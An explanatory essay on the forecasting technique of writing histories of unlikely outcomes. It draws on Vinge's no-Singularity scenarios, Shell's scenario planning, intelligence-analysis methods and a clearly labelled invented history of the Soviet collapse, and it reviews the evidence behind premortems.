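# Writing histories of unlikely futures as a forecasting exercise

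## What the exercise is and where it came from

Writing the history of an unlikely future is a forecasting exercise. The forecaster supposes that an outcome they do not expect has already happened, then writes the account that someone looking back might give of how it came about. The account gives the forecaster a list of things to watch for in the present. Intelligence analysts use a similar exercise called What If? analysis, and planners use the premortem, in which a team supposes that its plan has failed and asks why. Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, applied the exercise to a major prediction of his own.

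At a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute in March 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. That was in the abstract of *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In the body of the essay he gave a specific range, because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. He wrote, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He based this mainly on computer hardware, which had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades. He repeated the range, which now has four years left, in 2003, and later told a conference on applied AI that he still held to it (Vinge, 2010).

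Vinge called the event the Singularity. His neatest definition is in the notes to a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), which suppose that technology lets us create, or become, "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". He says that events after that are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. The word does not mean that anything becomes infinite, and fast technical progress alone does not qualify. He wrote in 1993 that without superhuman minds we would merely get more technical riches than we could absorb. In a 1998 discussion of the idea, critics most often objected to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Vinge still believed the claim intuitively, but granted that a more level-headed view seemed increasingly plausible to him.

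After predicting the Singularity, Vinge allowed in the next part of his essay that it might not happen. He wrote that he sometimes tried to imagine "the symptoms we should expect to see" if no Singularity was on its way. In one world he sketched, single neurons compute far more than most people believe, so the largest computers of 1992 fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers then never manage to automate the design work that further hardware progress requires, and performance curves begin to level off in the early 2000s. People end up with superb signal processing, but nothing ever "wakes up". Vinge thought they would probably consider this a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

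That single paragraph has an outcome, a cause, and a sign with a rough date. Analysts call Vinge's "symptoms" "indicators", meaning observable developments that would be more or less likely if the outcome were coming.

### Vinge's versions of the exercise

Vinge gave the clearest instructions five years later, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998). The economist Robin Hanson had invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and Vinge replied to the thirteen who did. In his experience, most people doubted that machines would ever reach even human-level intelligence. Hardly any of the thirteen had argued this, so Vinge did it himself in his reply to the philosopher Max More. "Pretend it is 2050", he wrote, that none of this ever happened, and that someone has asked you for an essay on why it was obvious all along that it could not. He added, with a smiley, that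 most analysts in 2050 would surely say it had been obvious.

The absence of any Singularity by 2050 is here the assumed outcome, the thing that the writer treats as settled. The essay is a retrospective, a story told from a later date to explain how that outcome came about. Vinge supplied the explanation too, in the form of a mock law that he named Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years.) According to the Counterpoint, the best that any software can do grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware beneath it:

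S = k · log H

If a machine whose hardware rates 1,000 on some scale is replaced with one that rates 1,000,000, the hardware is a thousand times better, but the best possible software is only twice as good, because the logarithm of a million is twice the logarithm of a thousand. If hardware keeps doubling at regular intervals, the best possible software improves only linearly, since each doubling adds the same fixed amount. Vinge did not claim that this was true. He called his wording "a bungle", since he had no measure of how effective a software system is, and trusted the analysts of 2050 to come up with a better one.

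What he did next is, to my mind's nearest equivalent in the forecasting literature, the step that separates the exercise from storytelling.

Disasters in large software systems would fit the Counterpoint, and he expected the Y2K problem to look in hindsight like the first famous one. But some disasters would also happen on the way to a Singularity, so they would be weak evidence for either future. He looked instead at how people build software, which would differ between the two. If it remained a branch of engineering, with deterministic methods, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems began to rely on non-deterministic, biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe those systems in animal terms. That prediction is specific enough to compare with the neural networks that followed.

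Vinge returned to the point in comments on his 1993 essay, dated 2003 and published in a later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He wrote that his original paragraph had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, that people might fail to organise the parts even with enough raw hardware. He suggested watching progress in large software projects and in applying biological models to massively parallel systems.

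In April 2005 he turned the habit into general advice for programmers at the USENIX conference. Under the heading "Defending against Futurology Foolishness", Vinge (2005) told them not to trust any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, or any single grand projection. They should work out several credible scenarios, then watch for symptoms, take the opportunities that turned up, and perhaps prevent some of the futures. He admitted that no set of scenarios covers every surprise. The advice fits poorly with his own record, since he had extrapolated his 1993 date range from a hardware trend and the Singularity is itself a very grand projection. He seems to have known where his own forecast was weakest.

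Three of his four scenarios for the programmers started from what can happen to an exponential curve. In "The Machines Stop", the curve collapses when a failure common to all semiconductors disables civilisation's computers. In "Legacy Software Forever", it flattens, programs bloat for less and less benefit, and programmers become archaeologists of old code. The third scenario is the Singularity, which happens if the curve continues for long enough. The fourth, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", assumes that hardware keeps improving for at least a few more years and that software improves in spectacular and malignant ways.

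The fullest treatment is a talk Vinge gave in February 2007 to the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes long-term thinking. He chose the topic because a Singularity would make long-term planning pointless, so anyone who wants to plan more than fifty years ahead has to assume that none occurs. Vinge called the first stretch of that future the Age of Failed Dreams and explained what would cause it. Nobody works out how to write the software. Projects that try to exploit ever more powerful hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it, and large automation schemes fail in public. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic control system, for example, could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide. Customers stop wanting better chips that they cannot use, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law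 fails with no physical limit in sight. Materials science then stagnates for lack of new computers. Data storage is among the last things to stall because it is simple and regular, so people are left with marvellous entertainment and vast databases that nobody can properly exploit.

The outcome is the same as in the 1993 paragraph, but the cause is different. In 1993, the brain was too powerful to match and hardware stalled. In 2007, software stalls first and causes hardware to stall too. A reader of the 1993 version would watch chip performance, while a reader of the 2007 version would watch for abandoned software projects, which would appear years before chip performance slowed.

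Beyond the Age of Failed Dreams, Vinge drew three long-run futures on a scale of tens of thousands of years. Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, wrote the foundation's summary of the talk, which fills in some details that the notes leave to the diagrams:

- In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives nations back to mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. One "bad afternoon" ends it, and the survivors dwindle to extinction.
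- In "The Golden Age", population settles peacefully at around three billion, and education and communication make people wiser than their elites.
- In "The Wheel of Time", catastrophes and recoveries follow one another indefinitely, and the people who matter most are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost techniques.

Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. He therefore argued that humanity, as a single experiment on one planet, should build self-sufficient settlements elsewhere. He also argued that it should reject any big programme of human spaceflight that does not first aim to cut launch costs at least tenfold.

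These are outlines. The 2007 notes are lecture slides, and only a few lines in them are written as if from a later date. The longest is set in 2040, when nerds in old-folks homes wander about asking where the Singularity is. His fiction goes further. The novel *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place thousands of years after hardware and software have stopped improving. But although he had told others to pretend they were writing an essay in 2050, he never published such an essay himself, with the events in order and an argument for what caused them.

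In his notes, Vinge warned anyone who found them out of context that he still regarded the Singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. Brand's summary omits "non-catastrophic", which makes the claim stronger, because Vinge took the catastrophes seriously. In a September 2005 talk, Vinge had been more cautious still, saying that the Singularity was "not at all a sure thing" (Vinge, 2005).

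### Kahn, Shell and the Global Business Network

The method predates Vinge. In the USENIX talk he pointed to the founders of the Global Business Network, a consultancy, and their work on oil prices, which drew on a practice that goes back to the Cold War. RAND, the American research organisation, dates its early work on scenarios to the late 1950s and 1960s. The historian Peter Galison traces the scenario to war gaming and to Herman Kahn, the RAND strategist who insisted that officials think through what would follow a thermonuclear war. In *On Thermonuclear War* Kahn worked through the World Wars in sequence, from the First to an imaginary Eighth. The reviewer James Davis Nicoll noticed that Kahn lists "Unexpected operational gaps" for the three historical periods but stops once he reaches the future. Anyone who writes invented history can make the same mistake, because the writer already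 knows everything that will happen in it.

*The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) defines a scenario as a description of a hypothetical sequence of events "that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", so the writer begins with the ending. Kahn recommended scenarios because they force analysts to deal with details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and because they can serve as artificial case histories where real cases are scarce, as they are for nuclear war. Critics objected that such stories might be so far from reality as to mislead. Kahn replied that nobody was using them to predict, and that the critics could hardly be certain what an unknown future would exclude. He also warned against considering only probable events, since many real sequences of events seem plausible only because they occurred, and "a man who knew no history might not believe any".

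The first half of that answer is fair, but if a scenario predicts nothing, no event can count against it.

The oil company Shell made the method famous. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), written by two former Shell employees, describes a contest between two projects begun there in 1965. One was the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer system that forecast cash flow six years ahead. It got a lot wrong even within that period, and Shell shut it down in the early 1970s. In the other project, Ted Newland worked alone with instructions to think about the future. He and a colleague sent the first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971. Pierre Wack, a former magazine editor, then joined to win the executives' attention. In some of the early scenarios, producing countries took power over the oil market from consumers and cut output to suit themselves. In October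 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, and an oil embargo followed.

Shell's experience is weak evidence that scenarios can predict events. The account comes from the company and its former staff. Shell (2013) says in its own history that its decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it", which may be true. But Shell issued six scenarios in January 1973 and two more nine months later, and with eight scenarios there was a good chance that one would resemble what happened. In the published sketch of the "Crisis Scenario", prices spiral after a late response to an energy gap, whereas the actual trigger was a war. The 1977 set included the "Carter Miracle", in which the American president's moral leadership restores the world's confidence. Wilkinson and Kupers base their case on benefits other than prediction. They argue that the stories broke the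 planners' habit of assuming that the future would look like the present, and let executives discuss awkward possibilities without having to defend a position.

Shell's planners refused on principle to attach probabilities to scenarios, and asked only that a scenario be plausible. Peter Schwartz, whom the Long Now Foundation's *Peter Schwartz* lists as head of the company's scenario work from 1982 to 1986, continued the practice after he left. According to strategy+business, he and his Shell colleague Napier Collyns co-founded the Global Business Network. Brand, who summarised Vinge's 2007 talk, was another founder of the firm, which Vinge had recommended to the programmers two years before that talk.

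### Scenarios, forecasts and scores

A scenario is a connected account of how a possible future could come about, with no probability attached. "Chip makers slow down because nobody can write software that needs faster chips" is a very short scenario. A forecast is its author's claim about what will happen, and a probability forecast puts a number on that claim, such as a 30% chance that chip makers will announce such a slowdown by 2030. Vinge's "I'll be surprised" is a forecast without a probability. A reader might take it to mean 75% or 95%, and the difference matters a good deal when judging the forecast later.

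The usual way to judge a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast. On the version that runs from 0 to 2, one adds up the squared errors for both possible answers, and lower is better. Suppose that a forecaster gives an event 75%, and therefore gives its absence 25%. If the event happens, the score is

(0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125.

If the event does not happen, a 75% forecast scores 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens, and someone who is certain and wrong scores 2.

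Because the Brier score squares errors, forecasters get their lowest expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 75% and reports it can expect an average score of 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.125 = 0.375. If they exaggerate to 100%, they can expect to score 0 three-quarters of the time and 2 the rest, for an average of 0.5. A single good score may be luck, so the measure is most useful over dozens of questions. A scenario without a probability cannot be given a Brier score.

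One source for a probability estimate is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class. If an agency has abandoned 10 of its last 40 large software projects, the base rate of abandonment is 25%, which is a sensible starting point for the next project. Choosing the reference class is harder than doing the arithmetic. Platt and Vinge used reference classes that were both real but supported opposite forecasts. In his remark to Vinge, Platt appealed to thirty years of confident predictions about thinking machines, none of which had come true by 1993. Vinge preferred to rely on the record of computer hardware, where people who bet on continued growth had done very well.

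Another source is a model-based forecast, which a forecaster computes from an explicit quantitative model such as a fitted trend or a simulation. Shell's Unified Planning Machinery produced forecasts of this kind. A simpler example uses figures from Vinge's 1993 essay. Some experts at a 1992 workshop thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. If computers double in power every eighteen months (an assumption added here for illustration), they would match the brain after about ten doublings, or fifteen years, around 2007. Others at the workshop suspected that the gap might be a factor of ten billion, which would take about 33 doublings and move the date to around 2042. The disagreement over the size of the gap therefore changes the forecast by 35 years. The model also has no term for software, which is where Vinge later came to expect the difficulty.

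## How to fix the outcome and write back from it

Vinge's brief instructions are to pretend it is 2050 and explain why no Singularity came. Intelligence analysts have longer instructions for this kind of exercise. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles Richards Heuer wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986, calls one version "Thinking Backwards". The analyst starts from the assumed event and asks what must have happened six months or a year earlier to set the stage, then what must have happened before that, and so on back to the present.

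As the US National Academies have noted, former intelligence officers devised most techniques of this type, so the advice comes mainly from experience on the job. Heuer's version, the later manuals and Vinge's own practice combine into six steps:

1. Choose an outcome and say who thinks it unlikely.
2. Define it so that people could later agree on whether it happened.
3. Assume that it has happened.
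4. Work backwards through the conditions it needed, then write forwards through dated events.
5. Write a second and a third history with different causes.
6. Mark each event that an observer could have seen early.

The example below is a history of the end of the Soviet Union, set in June 1992, as an analyst could have written it in November 1985. Knowledge of how the Soviet Union actually ended has influenced every detail, so the example shows what a finished retrospective looks like but provides no evidence that the method works.

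### Choosing and defining the outcome

Whether an outcome is unlikely is a matter of opinion, and the purpose of the exercise depends on whose opinion is used. If the writer thinks the outcome unlikely, the exercise tests the writer's reasoning. If experts do, it tests their consensus. If only the public does, the history mostly explains what experts already expect, which may be worth doing but will teach the experts little. The US Army's manual for intelligence analysts, *ATP 2-33.4* (2020), therefore has them state the conventional view before they imagine anything else.

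Papers from the time show the conventional view of the Soviet Union in 1985. *Moscow's Gorbachev*, a policy paper from that August, described Mikhail Gorbachev, who had taken power in March, as "a new leader in the old mold". It appealed to the "venerable wisdom" that nothing changes in the way the Kremlin operates. A 1982 CIA paper gave a gloomy assessment of the Soviet economy but also listed its strengths. The country led the world in producing oil, steel, iron ore and nickel, it had the largest military-industrial complex, and its leaders could direct resources to whichever region or sector they chose.

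The dissenters included the Soviet writer Andrei Amalrik, who had asked in the title of a 1970 essay whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. It still existed in November 1985, which probably made the idea of a collapse less credible. US officials also knew about the strains. That month, in *Draft National Intelligence Estimate*, Matlock (1985), a White House specialist on the Soviet Union, forwarded a draft CIA estimate about domestic stresses on the Soviet system. CIA analysts had just briefed the president on the same subject. A fair entry for step one would be that most Western specialists knew of the strains and expected the Soviet state to outlast them.

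Writing this down helps to show which assumption the conclusion depends on most. Heuer used the term "linchpin assumptions" for those that would change the conclusion if they failed. One here is that leaders who can command resources across fifteen republics can also command obedience there. The writer should challenge that assumption in the history.

Defining the outcome takes more work than choosing it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) lists common faults in the questions analysts set themselves. "What is the status of Russia's air defense system?" is too broad. Another bad example is whether Taiwan's government will collapse "when" China launches rockets, which assumes that China will launch them. Analysts writing a retrospective also build an assumption into the question, but they do so openly.

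Gary Oleson, an engineer at the contractor TASC, considered defining the outcome the most important step and perhaps the hardest (*The Catastrophe Method*, 2015). Oleson's example is an attack on the American electrical grid. The Northeast Blackout of 1965 affected a large population but lasted at most twelve hours in any one place, which Oleson counts as little more than an unscheduled holiday. Assuming "a blackout" is therefore too vague, and the analyst needs to specify an area and a duration. The longer the blackout has to last, the fewer causes could produce it, because an attacker would have to keep the grid down while engineers worked to restore it. If the specified blackout is too small or too short, it will have too many possible causes to investigate.

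The outcome "the Soviet Union collapses" is too vague. A better definition is: *by 31 December 1991 the United States treats Ukraine and at least four other republics outside the Baltic as independent states, and no common government makes law for them.* A new leader, a new name for the country or the loss of Poland would not count.

Two simpler definitions of independence would have failed. A seat at the United Nations would have been a poor test for Ukraine, which had held one since 1945. American recognition would have been a poor test for Estonia, because the United States had never accepted the 1940 Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. An analyst finds such problems only by checking whether the definition is already true.

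The United States recognised Ukraine on 25 December 1991, so the outcome would have met its deadline with six days to spare. With a deadline of June 1991, the same forecast would have been wrong. Deadlines are still useful, but a forecaster's apparent success can depend heavily on an arbitrary date.

A non-event is harder to define because it never happens on a particular day. It needs a deadline and a list of what would count against it. For example, "no country uses a nuclear weapon in war before 2040" has a clear deadline, but the writer still has to decide whether an accidental launch or a detonation at sea that killed nobody would refute it. Vinge gave his own non-event a date, 2050, but didn't list what would count against it, so people could argue for years over whether a given machine met his definition of the Singularity. Anyone writing a no-Singularity history has to settle that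 before starting.

### Backwards, then forwards

The third step is to assume the outcome and stop arguing about it. Doubts about the outcome go on a separate sheet. Heuer argues that this changes the question from whether something might happen to how it might happen, and keeps the analyst from being anchored in the present. Whether the new question produces better reasons has to be tested by experiment. A known drawback is that building a detailed scenario makes the event seem more probable, as Heuer warns in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of the book.

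The outcome should break no law of nature, and there should be enough time before the deadline for people to do what the story describes. This limit is more useful than the one in *ATP 2-33.4*, which warns that analysts may waste their time if the event is "inconceivable". The technique is meant to challenge people who strongly believe that something won't happen, and they are the most likely to find it inconceivable.

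Now the analyst works backwards. For a six-year history, steps of about a year are fine enough:

- **End of 1991.** The republics govern themselves. Moscow cannot or will not stop them, and Russia does not fight to keep them.
- **1990.** Leaders in the republics control money and police of their own. Leaders in Moscow disagree about using the army.
- **1989.** Some of the republics' leaders have authority that does not come from Moscow.
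- **1988.** People can attack Moscow in public without going to prison.
- **1986–87.** Gorbachev's first attempt to repair the economy fails, and he concludes that he must loosen political control.
- **1985.** A new leader wants growth, the economy is sluggish, and a war in Afghanistan is consuming money and soldiers.

Each line describes a condition, which several different events could satisfy. The analyst should resist naming events yet, because a vivid event tends to make the underlying condition easy to miss. For example, the line should say "officials in Kiev no longer take orders" rather than "Ukraine holds a referendum." The last line must describe the world as it already is. If it doesn't, the writer has left out a step or the deadline is too early.

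The backward pass can make a chain look tighter than it is, since every condition was chosen to lead to the next. Writing forwards tests it. At each date the people in the story know only what has happened so far, and each needs a reason to make the next move. The weak point here is 1989. Why would a Soviet leader let anyone gain authority that he had not given them? The list contains no answer, so the history has to supply one:

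> *June 1992.* Gorbachev began by curbing workers' drinking, demanding stricter management and spending more on machinery. By the end of 1987 output had hardly changed, and cheaper oil had cut the foreign currency that paid for imported grain. He blamed the officials who ran the factories and the republics, and let the newspapers attack them. In 1988 newspapers in Estonia, Georgia and Ukraine began to attack the central government as well. Gorbachev needed allies against his own party, so in 1989 he allowed elections with more than one candidate. The winners in the republics owed their jobs to local voters, and when the shops emptied in 1990, they kept food and fuel in their republics and stopped forwarding taxes to Moscow. Moscow sent troops to two capitals but withdrew them within a fortnight because half the Politburo refused to take responsibility for the deaths. Ukraine left in the spring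 of 1991, citing the article of the Soviet constitution that gave every republic the right to secede. The leaders of the Russian republic were tired of selling cheap oil to its neighbours, so they let Ukraine go. Five more republics had left by autumn.

The constitution of 1977 did contain that article, and Gorbachev had already begun a campaign against drinking by November 1985. The events after that date are invented, though several resemble what happened. Contested elections were held in 1989, and the price of oil fell sharply, though a year earlier than in the story. The story leaves out the attempted coup of August 1991, in which hardliners detained Gorbachev and destroyed what authority Moscow had left. Someone actually writing in 1985, without hindsight, would have got far more wrong.

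Even so, an honest version of this page would have been useful in 1985. Readers could have seen that the story depends on a leader who attacks his own party, and they could have disputed that claim, whereas "The Soviet Union might collapse" is too vague to dispute.

### More histories, and what to watch for

Writing only one history tempts the writer to believe it. Oleson advised analysts to be as exhaustive as possible about the routes to an outcome and to avoid converging on "a single attractive scenario". The next two histories should therefore differ from the first in what causes the outcome. Having Georgia leave before Ukraine is not enough, because that changes the order of events but not their cause.

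In a second history, Gorbachev's colleagues remove him in 1986, before he loosens any controls, and go back to discipline. Oil stays cheap, Western banks stop lending, and by 1989 Moscow cannot pay pensioners or soldiers outside Russia. The party bosses in the republics, who are all still loyal, take over the payrolls to prevent riots. By 1991 they are running separate states, which none of them had planned.

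The third history begins in Poland, where strikes spread in 1988 and the Soviet army goes in. The army now has two occupations to maintain, and conscripts from Ukraine and the Baltic stop reporting for duty. When protests reach Kiev, the generals refuse to begin a third occupation. Moscow has no one else to send, and the republics start to act independently.

The conditions that all three histories share are more informative than any one history alone. All three need officials in the republics who control money and police, and an army that will not or cannot restore order. Only the first needs a freer press. An analyst who had only the first history might therefore have relaxed if Gorbachev had been overthrown in 1986 and the censors had returned, even though the second history begins that way. Anyone who has read only one of Vinge's 1993 and 2007 accounts faces the same problem.

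Writing extra histories also lets the analyst rule some out. Oleson imagined an enemy disabling satellites in high orbit with a ground-based laser. Building one would take so much money and so many people that American agencies would already have noticed, so the analyst can drop that route and spend the time on ones that are harder to detect.

The last step is to go through the histories and mark what an outsider could have seen while there was still time to act. The dates below come from the invented histories.

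| Development | Where it appears | When an outsider could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers in the republics attack Moscow as well as local officials | Runaway reform | 1988, by reading them |
| Western banks refuse new loans | Bankruptcy | 1988 or 1989, from the banks |
| Ukrainian conscripts fail to report | Second occupation | 1989, in part, from émigrés and rumour |
| Republics pay their own police | All three | 1990, from diplomats and visitors |
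| Generals refuse to restore order | All three | Probably days before the end |

The sign in the last row is close to decisive, but it is nearly useless as a warning because by the time anybody outside the army knew of it, the outcome would have been imminent. The newspapers would have given three years' warning, but they are much weaker evidence, since a reformed and stable Soviet Union might also have had a lively press. Working out how much weight to give each sign is a separate calculation.

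Oleson added signs that a scenario is *not* developing, which people easily forget. If Moscow could still dismiss the party leader of a republic in 1990 and the replacement's orders were obeyed the next morning, that would count against all three histories. Without such signs on the list, an analyst can only become more alarmed. Oleson also recommended reviewing the list at intervals and choosing signs that show up in data analysts already have, because these take little effort to monitor.

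American analysts would have had plenty to review. A US intelligence estimate from November 1987, since released by the CIA, judged that Gorbachev's reforms could bring the largest changes in Soviet policies and institutions since the late 1920s. The CIA's *The Soviet Crisis* (1988) forecast no substantial economic improvement over the next five years and reported that consumers probably felt worse off than in 1985. Both assessments fit the early part of the first history, but they would fit a long decline equally well.

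In the more instructive estimate of November 1989, the agencies expected the domestic crisis to last beyond the next two years and to preoccupy the regime "for years to come", according to the text in Alpha History's *The Soviet system in crisis*. They thought Gorbachev's position in the leadership looked "relatively secure". But a leader can be secure among his colleagues while the state collapses. Writing a history that assumed the end of the state would have forced analysts to consider separately whether Gorbachev would keep his position and whether the state would survive. The contents list of the CIA's *At Cold War's End* shows that by November 1991 the agencies were writing about civil disorder in "the Former USSR".

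### What If? analysis and similar exercises

The steps above mostly follow What If? analysis as *ATP 2-33.4* describes it. Analysts assume the event has happened, select triggering events that make it plausible, build a chain of reasoning, and work backwards through what each stage required. They then identify one or more pathways, list indicators, consider the consequences and check the indicators periodically. The manual recommends the technique when a judgement relies on limited information or unproven assumptions, especially after a review has found a doubtful assumption that an important estimate depends on.

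The September 1962 estimate that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba looks in hindsight like a good candidate for this exercise. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's centre for intelligence analysis, explained that the analysts had not known how badly informed Nikita Khrushchev was about the seriousness of American warnings. Asking "Suppose the missiles are there; what did Khrushchev believe?" might have led someone to notice that gap, though it might also have produced many wrong answers.

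People most often confuse this method with High-Impact/Low-Probability analysis, which usually begins when new and fragmentary evidence suggests that a supposedly unlikely event might be coming. Analysts define the event, devise plausible pathways to it, and add possible triggers. They attach indicators to each pathway and look for anything that could deflect a bad outcome. Because they explore what the event would mean, they don't need to challenge the main judgement or argue about the odds. But if they mention that the odds are low, readers may stop paying attention.

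The manuals do not consistently distinguish What If? analysis from High-Impact/Low-Probability analysis. In *ATP 2-33.4*, What If? analysis "does not focus on the consequences" of an event, yet one of its steps is to consider them. According to Oleson, What If? analysis works back from a result to its causes, while High-Impact/Low-Probability analysis works forward from a worrying development to its effects. In practice, they differ most clearly in what prompts them. What If? analysis suited the Soviet question in 1985, when opinion was very settled and there was no strange new evidence. By late 1990, when the agencies were writing about a "deepening crisis", there was enough fresh evidence for High-Impact/Low-Probability analysis.

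Davis counted both as "alternative analysis", meant for dangers that analysts think unlikely or that depend on too many poorly understood factors for anyone to give odds with confidence. Davis also reported that such work had a reputation in some circles as analysis for its own sake that policymakers largely ignored. The six steps don't include finding a reader who has a decision to make, and perhaps they should.

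**Backcasting** also works backwards from a future, but from one that somebody wants. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982, in work on energy policy. A government might picture its country using half as much energy in thirty years, then work back to the building codes and power stations it would need by years twenty and ten. The steps are actions to take, whereas a What If? history gives events to watch for. Because a backcast assumes that someone is trying to bring about the outcome, a writer who carries that habit into a history of collapse will be tempted to invent a plotter. Gorbachev was trying to save the Soviet Union, and the CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) classes its collapse as a "system shock", the result of many people's actions without any one actor executing a master plan.

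In the version of the **premortem** that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, the leader tells a team about to begin a project to imagine that the project has been a disaster. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete. The planners then use the list to strengthen the plan. Experiments have tested parts of this procedure. Because a premortem asks for separate reasons rather than a dated sequence, it is much quicker than a retrospective but gives less idea of what would go wrong first.

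Intelligence agencies apply the premortem to judgements as well as plans. The 2013 CIA training aid recommends assuming that the existing analytic view is wrong and then brainstorming explanations that better fit the awkward data. In Heuer's nearly identical "Crystal Ball" exercise, the analyst imagines that a perfect source has said an assumption is false, and has to explain how that could be. For the Soviet case, either exercise might start from "Moscow's orders no longer carry weight in Kiev", a claim about the present that a diplomat could check.

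### Where the procedure breaks

The most common failure is to stop after one history, because the second is less fun to write and the first has usually persuaded everyone by then. Organisations make this worse. The CIA training aid lists pressure for consensus and "clean story lines" among the barriers to seeing a surprise coming, because such pressure suppresses discussion of unlikely outcomes, and a retrospective is by construction a clean story line. If a team has time for only three pages, three one-page histories will serve it better than a single polished one.

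A vague outcome makes the indicators hard to use later, because they can't distinguish the outcome from its absence unless someone has said what its absence would look like. Suppose the analyst of 1985 had assumed only that "the Soviet system is in crisis". By 1989 the agencies were using nearly those words as a title, so the analyst could have claimed success two years before the Soviet Union collapsed. But whether it would collapse was still an open question, since a crisis can deepen for decades or end in recovery.

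The third failure is a chain that depends on one dramatic trigger. The official steps somewhat encourage this, since *ATP 2-33.4* has analysts choose triggering events, such as the death of a leader or a natural disaster, before they build the chain of reasoning. The fashion for sudden shocks encourages it too. The Strategist's *Wildcard scenarios* (2026) urges forecasters to consider rare, high-impact events because projecting trends forward does not anticipate shocks. That is true, but a shock does little to a state that is not already fragile, and it is the fragility that an analyst can monitor.

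Even surprise attacks usually follow a political crisis. The CIA training aid cites the scholar Richard Betts, who found no significant twentieth-century case of a major surprise attack without one. But the aid treats the tipping points of system shocks as inherently unpredictable, so a writer who names the tipping point in a history is giving the most confident detail about the part they know least about.

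If a history depends on a war that has a 5% chance of breaking out before the deadline, it can be no likelier than 5%, however sound the rest of it is. If any of ten independent shocks could start the same chain of events, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The writer can check for dependence on a single trigger by replacing it with two or three others, one at a time, and seeing whether the later events still follow. If they do, the history describes a fragile state that different shocks could upset; otherwise, it depends on the original trigger.

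Amalrik's essay would have failed that check. He saw the national and social tensions that could pull the Soviet Union apart, and thought a war with China would set them off. That war never happened, and the country broke up seven years after the date in his title.

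## Whether assuming the outcome produces more and better reasons

Heuer recommended a step that psychologists call prospective hindsight, in which someone imagines that a future event has already occurred and explains it as they would explain a past one. Advocates say this helps people find reasons they would otherwise miss.

Assuming the outcome could help people produce more reasons, more varied reasons, or reasons that more often prove right. Suppose an analyst in 1985 lists four reasons why the Soviet Union might collapse, and a colleague who assumes the collapse lists six. If all six are economic (cheap oil, poor harvests, worn-out machinery and so on), they add little variety, and a shorter list that also covered the army and the republics' police would be more useful. Nobody could have checked whether any of the reasons were right until the collapse came. Researchers have mostly counted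 reasons or measured people's confidence. They have seldom measured variety and have hardly ever compared the reasons with what later happened.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

The most frequently quoted figure comes from 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, participants who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

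Klein (2007) wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". By adding "correctly", he presented a count of reasons as a measure of accuracy.

*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a medical paper about helping clinic patients to stop smoking, goes further. It credits the 1989 study with a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, which would mean that people get better at predicting events as well as explaining them. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* changes the figure to "a 30% chance of correctly identifying future outcomes". A 30% chance isn't an improvement, and on a yes-or-no question it would be worse than tossing a coin.

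The original finding is still useful, particularly for what it suggests about the cause. Prospective hindsight moves the writer to a later date and removes any doubt about what happened. In Vinge's instructions, "Pretend it is 2050" changes the date, and the statement that none of this ever happened removes the doubt. Mitchell and her colleagues varied the two separately and concluded that certainty mattered more. People gave longer explanations, with more specific happenings, for events that were certain, while placing an event in the past or the future made little difference by itself.

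If that is right, setting the history in 2050 adds little. A forecaster could write "there will certainly be no Singularity by 2050; explain why" and expect much the same benefit. Treating the outcome as certain may help because someone who has to explain a fact assumes that an explanation exists and keeps looking for it, while someone considering a possibility can stop at "probably not".

### Premortems against other ways of criticising a plan

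In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to evaluate a plan for responding to an outbreak of H1N1 flu. According to *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), a business-school project on premortems, some students did a premortem, others listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or wrote a general critique, and a control group did none of these. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after the premortem as after either kind of list. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

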